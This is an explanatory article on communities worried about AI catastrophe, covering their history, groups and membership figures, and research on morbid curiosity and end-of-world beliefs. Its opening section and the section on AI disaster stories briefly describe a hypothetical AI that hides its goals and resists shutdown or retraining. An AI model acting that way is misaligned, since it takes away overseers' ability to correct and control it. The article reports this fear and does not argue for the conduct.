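# Communities focused on AI catastrophe and the psychology of AI disaster stories

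## Who the communities are and what they fear

An AI catastrophe community is a group, online or in person, focused on the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a civilisation-scale disaster. The first groups formed around mailing lists and blogs in the 2000s. Today there are also web forums, research institutes, protest groups and video channels. The people involved disagree a good deal about how likely the disaster is and what to do about it. Many of them build or study AI for a living, and others came to the subject from school teaching or television.

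### The fear and its vocabulary

The basic fear is that people will permanently lose control of an AI system, and die or lose their say over the future as a side effect of its actions. Several companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people. Engineers do not write such a system's behaviour line by line; they train it on huge amounts of data, reward the results they like, and test what comes out. The system can therefore end up with goals its makers did not intend, and they may not notice. In a weak system, people can fix this fault. A system that plans and writes software better than its makers might prevent them from shutting it down or retraining it, because either would interfere with its goals. It would not have to be malicious or conscious to do this.

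Many people who work on AI reject this. Obsolete's newsletter post *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews that ran in MIT Technology Review after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It describes two opposing camps. Accelerationists think that AI is moving too slowly and that regulation may stifle it. Researchers who use the label "AI ethics" want regulation, but they tend to think that others overstate the speed of progress, and they have often dismissed talk of human-level machines as science fiction that distracts from present harms.

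An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, so a permanent dictatorship would count even if humanity survived. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing harm from AI, and only part of it concerns extinction.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The numbers are hard to compare because speakers differ on the outcome and the period they mean. Two people who both say 20% may mean different outcomes, or one may mean the next ten years and the other any time in the future. Campaigners have joked about this with a spinning "Wheel of P(doom)", which protesters hold in a photograph in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (October 2026). Its segments are an AI dictatorship,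 the death of everyone, human obsolescence and "We're OK".

"Doomer" is a label, often hostile, for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became the Trump administration's AI czar, used it that way when he declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Journalists also use it without much hostility. For example, Obsolete put it in the headline over largely sympathetic interviews, while noting that many of the people concerned prefer to be called advocates for AI safety. Some also reject the word's suggestion that disaster is imminent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Obsolete that the case for concern "isn't about imminence" and never depended on dangerous machines arriving next year. Campaigners object that the label makes people embarrassed to admit their worry to colleagues. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety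 needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (mid-2026), regard the "doomer caricature" as an attempt to cause that embarrassment.

### From mailing lists to Downing Street

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was arguing about the dangers of superintelligence on mailing lists by the early 2000s. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better, and its regulars (many call themselves rationalists) began discussing the subject too. They mostly kept the discussion within their own circles. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), this was partly deliberate, because people in the field worried that publicity might start a race to build the technology they feared.

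They had some reason to. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument from rationalist blogs to the New York Times best-seller list. According to Transformer, the book also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people could try a capable system, and experts began to revise their predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Obsolete that people had long expected it to be many decades away, and that most predictions now range from a few years to twenty.

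In 2023 the warnings reached a wider public. In March Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that he expected everyone on Earth to die if a too-powerful AI were built under present conditions. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, date, mechanism or policy, which is presumably why people who agreed on little else could sign it. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer expected extinction, though it is good evidence that they did not think the idea absurd. After the statement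 was published, it became much harder to describe the fear as the private obsession of one forum.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Transformer treats the book as part of a sharp turn toward mass persuasion by people who had regarded it as a distraction for decades. Protest turnout was small at first. When Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco the following March, somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came.

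In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", Koopman (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and campaigners cited that figure at the gates of Downing Street, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Tens of thousands of people signed up to the protest group PauseAI UK within days. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) quotes its director, Joseph Miller, recalling that "there were just the two of us" at the group's first protest three years earlier.

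### Five groups that outsiders confuse

News coverage tends to lump together groups that have little to do with each other. These groups mostly do their own counting, and they count in different ways. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) compiled a roundup of the grassroots organisations in November and warned that the organisations had written most of the entries themselves and that nobody had independently checked the claims. The same caution applies to most of the figures below.

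On the discussion forums, the best known of which is LessWrong, people write long posts and criticize each other's. The Effective Altruism Forum overlaps with LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning, and it directed a lot of early money and talent into AI safety. In a typical post from November 2026, Katja Grace sets out a plan for a new membership group and asks for objections before starting it (Grace 2026, *Memo*). The size of these forums is hard to measure because counts of accounts, readers and regular writers would differ widely, and there does not seem to be a recent, reliable count of any of them for LessWrong.

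Professional researchers and laboratory staff test models for dangerous behaviour, study how training goes wrong, and draft rules. Some post on the forums, though many do not. Obsolete drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, including Hinton, Bengio and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the cautionary forecast "AI 2027". These are prominent people, and the sample doesn't show how large the field is. Any total would depend on whether it included the engineers who build the models, which is a sensitive subject. A survey around 2024 asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes their own community was making. Transformer quotes one of them, Daniel Filan, as saying that if people "super concerned about climate change" had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

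The forums, the laboratories and the protesters are not a single movement. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, which a PauseAI organiser posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the forum's "abstruse culture and rules". The organiser expects meaningful technical safety work only after governments have stopped companies from building stronger systems.

The best figures are for the campaign groups, but they still need care, partly because signing up, marching and paying for membership are very different degrees of involvement. PauseAI wants a halt to the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI, under an international treaty. Joep Meindertsma started it on a Discord chat server in 2023. Da Rui and Fournes report that by mid-2026 it had more than fifteen national groups and about two hundred people a month applying to volunteer, after three years on less than $600,000.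 (PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership.) Members hand out leaflets, write to politicians, train new organisers and march. About 300 people joined its London march in February 2026, which it ran together with groups concerned about present-day harms. On 21 November it held what it called its largest rally so far. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the crowd at around 1,000, and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* agrees, while Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) gives only "hundreds". Even the higher figure is a small fraction of the tens of thousands who had signed up in September. The French chapter, the first to fund itself, had a little over a hundred paying members in mid-2026.

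ControlAI is a non-profit that works mainly on legislators, briefing them on extinction risk and giving the public tools for writing to them. According to its *2025 Impact report*, it briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside analysis, counts 125 British parliamentarians, 32 of them from the devolved legislatures, who had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026. The same analysis puts ControlAI's mailing list at over 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK. Those 50,000 or so British subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails, so most had never sent one.

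Stop AI, in the San Francisco area, prefers civil disobedience and has blockaded OpenAI's entrance. There seems to be no reliable membership figure. The group is separate from Stop the AI Race, which held the March 2026 protest where Soares spoke. A newer group, Humans in Control, which Gates founded in January 2026, trains American volunteers to lead local teams and give talks, looking ahead to the 2028 presidential election. Its organisers connect child safety, job losses and surveillance to the danger of losing control of AI, but admit that people may care about those issues without wanting to organise around loss of control.

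PauseAI already has that problem. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia guessed that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Some protests that look similar come from other movements. Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug marched to Downing Street on 5 December 2026 with placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us", but energy use and corporate power were prominent concerns, and on its *About Us* page Pull The Plug demands binding citizens' assemblies and doesn't mention extinction. The movements are also becoming harder to tell apart. The partners for Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, an American protest on 20 October, ranged from National Nurses United to Stop the AI Race, and the organisers put the above-10% estimate on the sign-up page.

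Creators and their audiences are by far the largest group, if subscribers count as members. Team Human's statement, *#TeamHuman*, calls for a global slowdown, and the Center for AI Safety will deliver it to lawmakers. The creators behind it, including Mark Rober and the channel Kurzgesagt, claim more than 300 million subscribers combined. Many subscribers must follow several of these channels, and most presumably came for the science experiments. The figure measures how many people a warning could reach. A few creators make the risk their main subject. One is John Sherman, a former television producer who knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's TIME article and now runs the AI Risk Network.

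The last group is people who read alone. They follow the news, and perhaps a newsletter or a forum they never post on, but they don't appear on any list. Wiblin's *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) addresses them directly, as people who fear a catastrophe and see nothing they could do about it. Grace's planned group, Firebell, would suit them too, since people join by endorsing a statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, and then tell others. Nobody can count these readers, and polls are a poor substitute. Wiblin cites large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia who think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but most of them seem to be worried about something other than existential risk, which came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic in a 2025 poll cited by Transformer.

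### Fascination, belief and dread

In October 2026, Huck magazine profiled Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who wanted to cure death. She studied biology on the side, learned about AI, and became convinced that it could wipe out humanity within two years. She put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI. She told the magazine that she cries about it "a few times a week."

She combines fascination, belief and dread. Fascination is interest that holds a person's attention. Belief is a judgement that the catastrophe is likely, or at least likely enough to act on. Dread is the fear a person feels at the prospect. A person can have one without the others, but they so often occur together in the people journalists write about that it is easy to take one as proof of the rest. Someone can watch hours of videos about rogue machines and find the idea far-fetched. Somebody else might put the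 chance of disaster at 2% and lie awake over it. The majorities in Wiblin's polls hold a mild form of the belief with little dread; they think AI is moving dangerously fast, but the issue is not very important to them.

Beliefs about extinction can also depend on whether someone expects a pause. Miller told Foot that without a pause, 10% was "somewhat optimistic". He also said he did not think humanity would go extinct, because he expected people to see the danger and stop.

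## Why people seek out stories of disaster

Morbid curiosity is interest in information about death, violence or harm. Psychologists who study it regard it as a normal trait, not a disorder, and it is stronger in some people than in others. It helps explain why people watch true crime and slow down to look at car accidents, and it may also help explain why they read forecasts that AI will kill everyone.

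Curiosity often occurs with other reactions, such as fear, so a person can want to get away from something and also want a closer look. People can also be curious about something they don't enjoy, which psychologists describe as wanting without liking. Oosterwijk (2017), in *Choosing the negative*, cites an experiment in which people found disturbing art both unpleasant and interesting. Worry differs from curiosity because it holds a person's attention on a danger whether or not they want to know more about it. For example, people with a phobia of spiders find it hard to look away from a picture of one, even though they aren't curious about spiders.

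Being interested in something is also different from believing it is real. In *The psychology of morbid curiosity*, Scrivner (2021) built a questionnaire to measure the trait and dropped a draft item about belief in ghosts because the other items were about interest.

### What people choose to look at

Most earlier studies asked people how interesting they found unpleasant pictures, or timed how long they looked at them. Oosterwijk, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, tested whether people would choose such pictures when they could easily avoid them. In the first main study, 50 students each completed 60 trials. On each trial, a student saw two small pictures side by side for two seconds, then pressed a key to choose one, which filled the screen for four seconds. The instructions called it a study of how people explore visual information and did not mention morbid curiosity.

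The negative pictures came in three types. Some were social scenes of violence or death, such as a man being beaten in a subway or a group standing around a dead body. Others were close-ups of injuries, such as a severed hand, and the rest showed threatening animals. In half of the trials the other picture was neutral, for example a household object or people walking in a street. (In the other half both pictures were negative.)

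A household object is dull and has no people in it, so the students might have been avoiding boredom. For the second study, with 50 new students, Oosterwijk therefore paired each negative picture with one that had a similar layout and number of people, animals or body parts. The alternative was either neutral, such as people waiting at a bus stop, or pleasant, such as a family dinner. In the third study, 73 students chose between short written descriptions, much as they would between headlines. One pair was "firemen carry a dead woman" and "friends carry a smiling friend". The table shows the share of trials in which students chose the negative picture.

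| Negative picture | Alternative | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scene of violence or death | Neutral | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| Social scene of violence or death | Pleasant | – | 43% | 47% |
| Close-up of an injury | Neutral | 43% | 36% | 35% |
| Close-up of an injury | Pleasant | – | 35% | 32% |
| Threatening animal | Neutral | 35% | 39% | – |
| Threatening animal | Pleasant | – | 30% | – |

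Students preferred the negative picture only when it showed a social scene and the alternative was neutral. In the second study, this preference was no longer statistically significant after Oosterwijk corrected for the number of comparisons. Students did not prefer any type of negative picture to a pleasant one. Still, 30% is a high rate for choosing a picture that students could avoid by pressing a different key.

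Students also varied widely around the averages, with some never choosing a negative picture and others always choosing one. All of them had signed up after a warning that the material might be shocking, which probably kept out some of the most reluctant people. Looking at a picture for four seconds is a very small commitment, so the experiment does little to explain why somebody would read about extinction for years.

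### A taste for dangerous minds

Scrivner's questionnaire, the Morbid Curiosity Scale, measures how people differ in morbid curiosity. People rate 24 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The statements cover the minds of dangerous people, violence, damage to the body, and paranormal danger. One is about watching an interview with an imprisoned serial killer, and another is about seeing how an autopsy is done. The scores are stable. When 249 people answered twice, four to six weeks apart, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match.

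Scrivner then gave 137 people the scale and a choice task modelled on Oosterwijk's. They made 32 choices between morbid and ordinary material, such as an interview with an FBI profiler or one with an astronaut. On average, they chose the morbid option 46% of the time. Scores on the scale accounted for 53% of the variation in how many morbid options people chose, which is remarkably high for a personality questionnaire. Part of the reason must be that the task covered the same topics as the questionnaire, which people had only just filled in. Someone who had agreed that violent minds are interesting would presumably then choose the interview with the profiler.

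In the first study that Scrivner reports, participants agreed more with the items on dangerous minds than with those on the other three topics. Wylie and Gantman (2023) examined this interest further in *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others*, beginning with 132 of the most-watched Netflix titles in the United States over five months. The more immoral viewers judged the main character to be, the more hours people had spent watching, but the correlation was only 0.13, which explains less than 2% of the variation in viewing hours.

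One of their later experiments gives a clearer result. Participants saw the names of 30 invented people, each with a label saying that earlier raters had found the person morally good, bad or ambiguous. For each name, they could turn over a card from a "Learn" deck, which told them what the person had done, or from a "Describe" deck, which showed a face. The odds of choosing "Learn" were 2.53 times as high for bad people as for good ones. So if someone chose it half the time for good people, they would choose it about 72% of the time for bad ones. Wylie and Gantman interpret this as a search for explanations. That interpretation may go a little too far, since the "Learn" cards listed what people had done but not why.

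People are curious about good people as well as villains. In another of the experiments, 305 participants chose whose mind they wanted to learn about. They picked good people about as often as bad ones, ambiguous people less often, and average people least. How often they chose the "Learn" deck varied only slightly with their scores on a short version of Scrivner's scale. Curiosity about other people's motives seems to be common even among those with little interest in the macabre.

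### Why it might appeal

Scrivner suggests that morbid curiosity helps people learn about threats at a safe distance. A story can teach something about murderers, for example, without the risk of meeting one. If so, morbidly curious people should be more likely to enjoy stories that centre on a threat, but little more likely to enjoy other stories. Scrivner tested this by asking 317 Americans which kinds of film and television they were fans of. After adjustment for age, sex, income and general personality, morbid curiosity predicted being a fan of crime (a standardised coefficient of 0.51, where 0 means no relation), horror (0.48), apocalyptic stories (0.33) and alien invasions (0.25). It did not predict being a fan of romance (0.00) or of science fiction in general (0.07).

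Other results fit this theory less well. Dangerous animals have always killed people, yet Oosterwijk's students mostly chose not to look at pictures of them. A defender can reply that people have little left to learn from another picture of a shark, but replies like that make the theory hard to refute. Wylie and Gantman's participants said that average people revealed the most about real life, but still chose to read about them least. Their curiosity also didn't predict how well they did on a memory test afterwards. Perhaps people want to feel that they are learning about a danger, whether or not they learn much.

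An older explanation, from the psychologists Zuckerman and Litle in 1986, is that people look at horrible things for the arousal they produce. If so, thrill-seekers should be the most curious, and the most intense material should attract the most interest. Thrill-seekers do score higher on Scrivner's scale, with a correlation of 0.49. But the prediction about intensity fits the evidence poorly. Oosterwijk's three types of negative picture had similar arousal ratings, yet students chose the social scenes far more often than the animals. Students who found the pictures more intense did not choose them more often either.

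The preference for social scenes makes more sense if people are looking for explanations. The economist George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity arises from a gap between what people know and what they want to know. His theory predicts that unfinished scenes and puzzling people will hold attention best. A crowd around a body makes a viewer wonder who died and what will happen next, while a severed hand leaves less to work out. The results from the "Learn" deck also fit the theory. But it seems to imply that people will be most curious when they are least sure of the answer, and Wylie and Gantman found a weak relation in the opposite direction. People who were more confident about what somebody was like tended to be more curious about them. Maybe people have to know something about a subject before they notice what they don't know.

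Unlike these explanations, the critic Susan Sontag's 1965 essay on 1950s science fiction films, "The Imagination of Disaster", gives special importance to the size of the disaster. Sontag thought that people lived under two threats, "unremitting banality and inconceivable terror" (quoted in Slate, 2013). She thought the films eased the first by taking viewers out of their dull lives and into a planetary emergency with a happy ending, and the second by making nuclear destruction so familiar that it became easier to bear. But she criticized the films as an "inadequate response" to the real danger.

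If her account is right, a threat to the whole world should grip people more than the same threat to one town, bored people should be especially keen on such stories, and regular viewers should become less afraid. The Slate writer disputes the last point, arguing that the films make viewers uneasy and therefore more sensitive to the danger. Neither critic collected data from viewers. Oosterwijk's pictures don't test the first prediction, because they varied the kind of harm but not the number of people threatened.

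C. S. Lewis liked stories with large stakes for a calmer reason. In an essay in Rose's collection *Science Fiction*, he writes that it is "sobering and cathartic" to think now and then about humanity's smallness and the fate of the species. He compares reading such stories to leaving a heated argument below deck and going up to look at the sea. A reader like this might be fascinated by extinction but have no interest in autopsies or executions. That reader would probably score low on Scrivner's scale.

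### What an AI disaster adds

These findings can be applied to stories about AI only by inference. The participants looked at photographs, rated films and read about invented people, and none of the 24 items on Scrivner's scale mentions a machine or a danger to humanity as a whole. The closest evidence is the result for fans of apocalyptic and alien-invasion stories, since invading aliens, like the AI in disaster stories, are more capable than people and have their own plans. But being a fan of such films is very different from reading technical forecasts. A direct test would compare the scores of people who follow AI risk with those of similar people who don't.

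Subject to that caution, AI disaster stories have some attractions that stories about floods or plagues mostly lack. The most obvious is an agent with intentions: the AI in a typical extinction scenario has goals, may conceal them, and reacts when people try to stop it. If people are as curious about dangerous minds as the experiments suggest, such a story should hold their attention longer than one about a flood.

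Scrivner and Stubbersfield's *Curious about threats*, which reports three studies of conspiracy theories, gives some support for this. Morbid curiosity had a correlation of 0.32 with belief in such theories among 144 Americans. In a choice task with 255 others, people who chose more morbid material also chose more often to read the conspiratorial explanation of an event (a correlation of 0.26). Curiosity about the minds of dangerous people was the part of the trait most closely related to both belief and choice. Morbid curiosity was related nearly as strongly to harmless conspiracy theories, such as the secret death of Paul McCartney, as to theories about plots against people's health. Much of the attraction therefore seems to be the plotters themselves rather than the harm they threaten.

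The comparison only concerns what holds attention and shouldn't count against the AI argument itself. A conspiracy theory typically persists without good evidence and needs a secret group of hostile people, whereas the argument about AI needs neither a secret group nor malice. It's also unclear whether readers think of the AI as a dangerous mind or as a very complicated accident. If the latter, the findings about serial killers and plotters may not apply.

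The story is also an intellectual puzzle about how people could keep control of something that plans better than they do. When somebody proposes a safeguard, the reader can try to work out how the system would get around it, without any special equipment. Epidemics contain puzzles too, but most of them require data or training. Sontag describes a typical film plot in five phases, and in the last one the scientists tell each other that the invaders "must be vulnerable to something" and find the weakness just in time. A warning that ends in extinction has no such scene, so readers who want one have to look for the weakness themselves.

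That search gives the reader a role. In the first phase of Sontag's plot, usually only one person, often a young scientist, sees the threat, and neighbours and colleagues refuse to believe it. Somebody who takes AI warnings seriously before their friends do is in much the same position, which can be flattering. The role may especially appeal to people who write software, since it makes their skills important. Slate quotes the critic Peter Biskind as saying of 1950s films that "where science caused the problem, science often solved it too."

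Other dangers offer some of this. Nuclear war has enemies with intentions, and a plague gives nurses and volunteers plenty to do. AI is unusual in offering all of this to someone sitting at a computer who has only just heard of the problem. This might explain why the story is gripping, but it has no bearing on whether the role is real.

### Three readers

It can be hard to tell whether someone believes a prediction of disaster or is only gripped by it. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, suggests two ways to tell. One is to look at the evidence the person cites or finds moving, because someone content with very weak evidence probably doesn't care much whether the story is true. The other is to see whether the prediction changes what the person does. Levy suspects that many people who watched the television series *Ancient Aliens* were absorbed in a kind of make-believe,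 even if some would have said they believed it. Similarly, 8% of people in one international poll expected the world to end in December 2012, but few seem to have taken out large loans in the expectation of never repaying them.

Levy contrasted them with climate scientists, who hold their evidence to a high standard, worry about the future and sometimes decide not to have children. Levy was less sure about AI. Some people who talk about p(doom) probably enjoy the prediction without believing it, but Levy thought it was too soon to say whether the experts among them were true believers responding to good evidence.

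A man might read extinction scenarios on the train the way other people read crime novels, and like the clever ones best. Morbid curiosity describes him well. He has changed nothing in his life because of these scenarios, so by Levy's behaviour test he doesn't really believe them, but the test could be wrong here. He might believe them and see nothing useful to do, like the people Wiblin addresses who feel powerless about AI risk. Or he might put the chance of extinction at 2%, which could be a reasonable basis for keeping most of his plans. It would help to ask what evidence he finds convincing. If he cares only about how good the story is, Levy is probably right about him.

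A researcher who finds the same scenarios painful to read might still leave her field to work on AI safety. Curiosity may be why she opened the first one, since people often want to see things they don't enjoy. But belief in the scenarios explains her change of career much better than curiosity does. A choice in Oosterwijk's experiment took up four seconds of a student's time, and the results give no reason to think curiosity would carry someone through retraining and a new job.

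When someone changes careers to work on AI risk, the move is weaker evidence that they believe in the danger if the new job also brings a good salary or colleagues they admire, because they then had other reasons to take it. Even a pure sacrifice would show only that they were sincere. Levy points out that a few members of religious movements that expected the end of the world also gave up jobs and money, and those predictions were wrong. Judging whether the person is right requires looking at their evidence.

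The hardest case is doomscrolling, which means reading one piece of bad news after another long after wanting to stop. Oosterwijk warns against treating long looking as a sign of intense curiosity, because people also look at negative things for a long time when they are anxious and watching for danger. Partly for this reason, the study let students choose the pictures instead of timing how long they looked. Scrivner suggests that anxiety and morbid curiosity may share some psychological mechanisms, since both make people alert to threats and both seem to go with a taste for frightening entertainment. The difference is that curious people often enjoy the experience, unlike anxious people.

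Another sign is whether the reader's interest fades after getting an answer, as curiosity about a particular question should. An anxious reader usually wants to know whether the catastrophe will happen, and no single news story can settle that, so the next one always seems worth opening. Scrivner and Stubbersfield mention a similar pattern with conspiracy theories, which attract anxious people but do not seem to calm them. Wylie and Gantman saw a mild version in their experiments, where participants were most curious about the bad people but found what they learned about them less satisfying than what they learned about average people.

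If the scrolling interferes with someone's sleep or work, it is better to treat it as an anxiety problem than as an unusual taste in reading. Levy's behaviour test is not much use here, because the hours of reading are a real change in behaviour but don't show that the person expects the disaster.

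## Who believes the world is ending, and what the belief predicts

Between about 10% and 40% of Americans think the end of the world is near, depending on how a survey words the question. Most of them probably aren't thinking of AI, and many expect God to bring the end about. But psychologists have studied this larger group much more than they have studied people who fear AI, so it is a sensible place to start when asking what the belief predicts.

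### How common the belief is

In April 2022 Pew Research Center asked 10,156 American adults, recruited through random samples of home addresses, whether "we are living in the end times", and 39% said yes (*About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe…*). The share was 76% among members of historically Black Protestant churches, 63% among evangelicals, 27% among Catholics and 23% among people with no religion.

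The wording of the question matters a lot. In the same survey, only 10% of adults thought Jesus would definitely or probably return during their lifetime. So at least roughly three quarters of those who said they were living in the end times did not say they expected to see the event Christians most associate with the end times.

JD Vance, the US vice president, gave a similarly loose answer on a podcast in 2026. He said he "wouldn't be shocked if we are living in the end time", then added that the end might be months or thousands of years away. The political scientists Neiheisel and Djupe (2026), in *Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?*, think this vagueness is typical. They argue that since the late 1970s the public has lost interest in the rival timetables that theologians debate, and has kept only a general feeling that current events look like the beginning of the end. Pew's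 figures fit this fairly well. A fifth of Americans think the world will get worse before Jesus returns, 3% think it will get better, and a third think nobody can know.

In Neiheisel and Djupe's surveys, 33% of people in 2021 and 29% in 2023 agreed that "we are currently entering into the prophesied End Times". It isn't clear how seriously to take such answers. In a 2012 poll, one in seven people around the world said the end was near, and Levy treats this as a case of people giving answers they don't really believe. But Neiheisel and Djupe report that Americans with apocalyptic beliefs are more likely to stockpile supplies and guns, so at least some of them seem to pass Levy's test of whether a belief changes what a person does.

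People may also answer yes out of general pessimism. *The end is nigh and here's why*, an essay in the newsletter Experimental History, reports that 59% of Americans in 2017 called the present the lowest point in the nation's history that they could remember, including some who could remember the Second World War. In 2024 the figure was 67%. On this account, people first become convinced that things keep getting worse, then extrapolate to the end of the world, and add the theology later.

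### When extinction became thinkable

People have expected the end of the world for thousands of years, but the idea that humanity might simply die out is much newer. The philosopher Émile Torres traces its history in the 2023 book *Human Extinction* using the term "existential mood", which means roughly what people in a given period take for granted about whether humanity can go extinct, what could cause it, and how soon.

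Torres finds five such moods in Western history. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, nearly everybody assumed that humanity was indestructible. Christians expected a last judgement but believed that people would go on existing after it. Then physicists worked out that the sun and the universe must run down, which made extinction look certain but extremely remote. Nuclear weapons meant that people could cause it themselves, within a human lifetime. In the 1980s and early 1990s, as scientists came to accept that an asteroid had probably killed the dinosaurs, they began to take sudden natural catastrophes seriously. The fifth mood, which dates from around 2000, is the suspicion that the worst dangers are still to come, mainly from technologies that nobody has finished building.

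The first AI catastrophe communities formed in the 2000s, within the last of these periods. Torres's account helps explain why their fear made sense to people then and would have made little sense in 1750. It doesn't establish whether the fear is correct, since a change of mood can come from a discovery, as it did with nuclear weapons.

Surveys suggest that religious belief in the end of the world, the oldest kind, is still common. In a Pew survey, more than half of Americans said that Jesus will return to Earth someday. Most of them presumably expect humanity to survive in some form, even if the world as they know it doesn't.

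Torres thinks that belief in human immortality once kept people from taking extinction seriously. Experiments give this only partial support. Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues ran five studies of how people react to predictions that humanity will end, reported in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*. In the first two, firm believers in an immortal soul were less resistant than other people to an article making such a prediction, perhaps because they felt they had less to lose. But in the other three, believers became more resistant to scientific evidence for the end of humanity after thinking about symbolic immortality, which means living on through something that outlasts you, such as children or a body of work.

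### Five ways to expect the end

A poll that asks only whether the end is near groups together people who mean very different things. Matthew Billet, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean humans will go extinct, some mean civilisation will collapse or be transformed, and others mean a comet or a solar flare will destroy the planet.

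Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, therefore built a questionnaire called the End of World Beliefs Scale. It has 25 items and gives each person five scores:

- **Perceived closeness** is how soon the person thinks the end will come.
- **Anthropogenic causality** is how far they think human actions will cause it.
- **Theogenic causality** is how far they think God or another supernatural force will cause it.
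- **Personal control** is how much influence they think they have over it.
- **Emotional valence** is whether they think the end will ultimately be good or bad.

Human and divine causes have separate scores because a person can believe in both. Someone might expect God to end the world through a nuclear war that people start.

The team developed the scale in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, some of them students. The scores were distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death. After registering its hypotheses and analysis plan, the team surveyed 1,409 American adults in mid-2025. The participants were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

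In a survey by Billet's team, 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, according to Felton's *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (2026). Only 11% of 1,600 people agreed with a very similar statement in a 2009 LifeWay Research survey, according to Baptist Standard's *End of the world?* (2009). The difference may partly reflect who was surveyed. Billet's team set out to compare religious groups and probably recruited far more Jews and Muslims than a random sample would contain. Pew's sample was seven times as large and still had too few of either group to analyse separately. Neiheisel and Djupe repeated their own question in a second survey and found a small fall in agreement.

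Religious groups differed greatly in their beliefs. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that Muslims had the highest average scores on all five dimensions. Among the Christian groups, evangelicals were the most likely to think that the end of the world was close, that God would cause it and that it would be good. Nonreligious people scored lowest on closeness and divine cause, but they were about as likely as everyone else to think that humans could cause the end.

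Younger people generally held stronger beliefs than older people, except among evangelicals and Muslims. Other traits mattered less. Felton quotes the paper as saying that income and status explained less than 6% of the variation in the beliefs, as did political orientation, while ethnicity and gender each explained less than 2%.

### What the beliefs predict

After filling in the scale, each participant answered questions about one randomly assigned category of global risk. The categories were economic (e.g. a debt crisis), environmental, geopolitical (e.g. nuclear war), societal (e.g. a pandemic) and technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme measures against it: spending 10% of US GDP (about three trillion dollars a year), imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government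 and the social order.

People were randomly assigned a danger, so they couldn't pick the one they already worried about. Their beliefs about the end of the world weren't randomised, so the results below are still correlations. They combine accounts from *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, StudyFinds and Petrova (2026).

| Dimension | Higher scores went with |
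|---|---|
| The end is close | Seeing the risk as more severe; more support for extreme measures |
| Humans will cause it | Seeing the risk as more severe; more support for extreme measures |
| God will cause it | Less support for extreme measures |
| I have some control over it | More tolerance of the risk; more support for extreme measures |
| It will be good | More tolerance of the risk; more support for extreme measures |

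The first row shows that people in this sample who expected the end soon were keener than others to act. This counts against the common assumption that such people stop caring about the future, although those who expected God to end the world fit the stereotype of passivity better.

According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. That is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.4, which is fairly strong for a survey of attitudes but leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. The beliefs still predicted people's answers after the researchers adjusted for neuroticism, political conservatism and other factors.

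StudyFinds goes further and concludes that the beliefs predict "risk behavior" better than politics does, but the survey asked for opinions and didn't observe behaviour. The article supports the comparison with the figure of less than 6% for politics, but that figure measures how well politics predicts end-of-world beliefs, not how well it predicts attitudes to risk.

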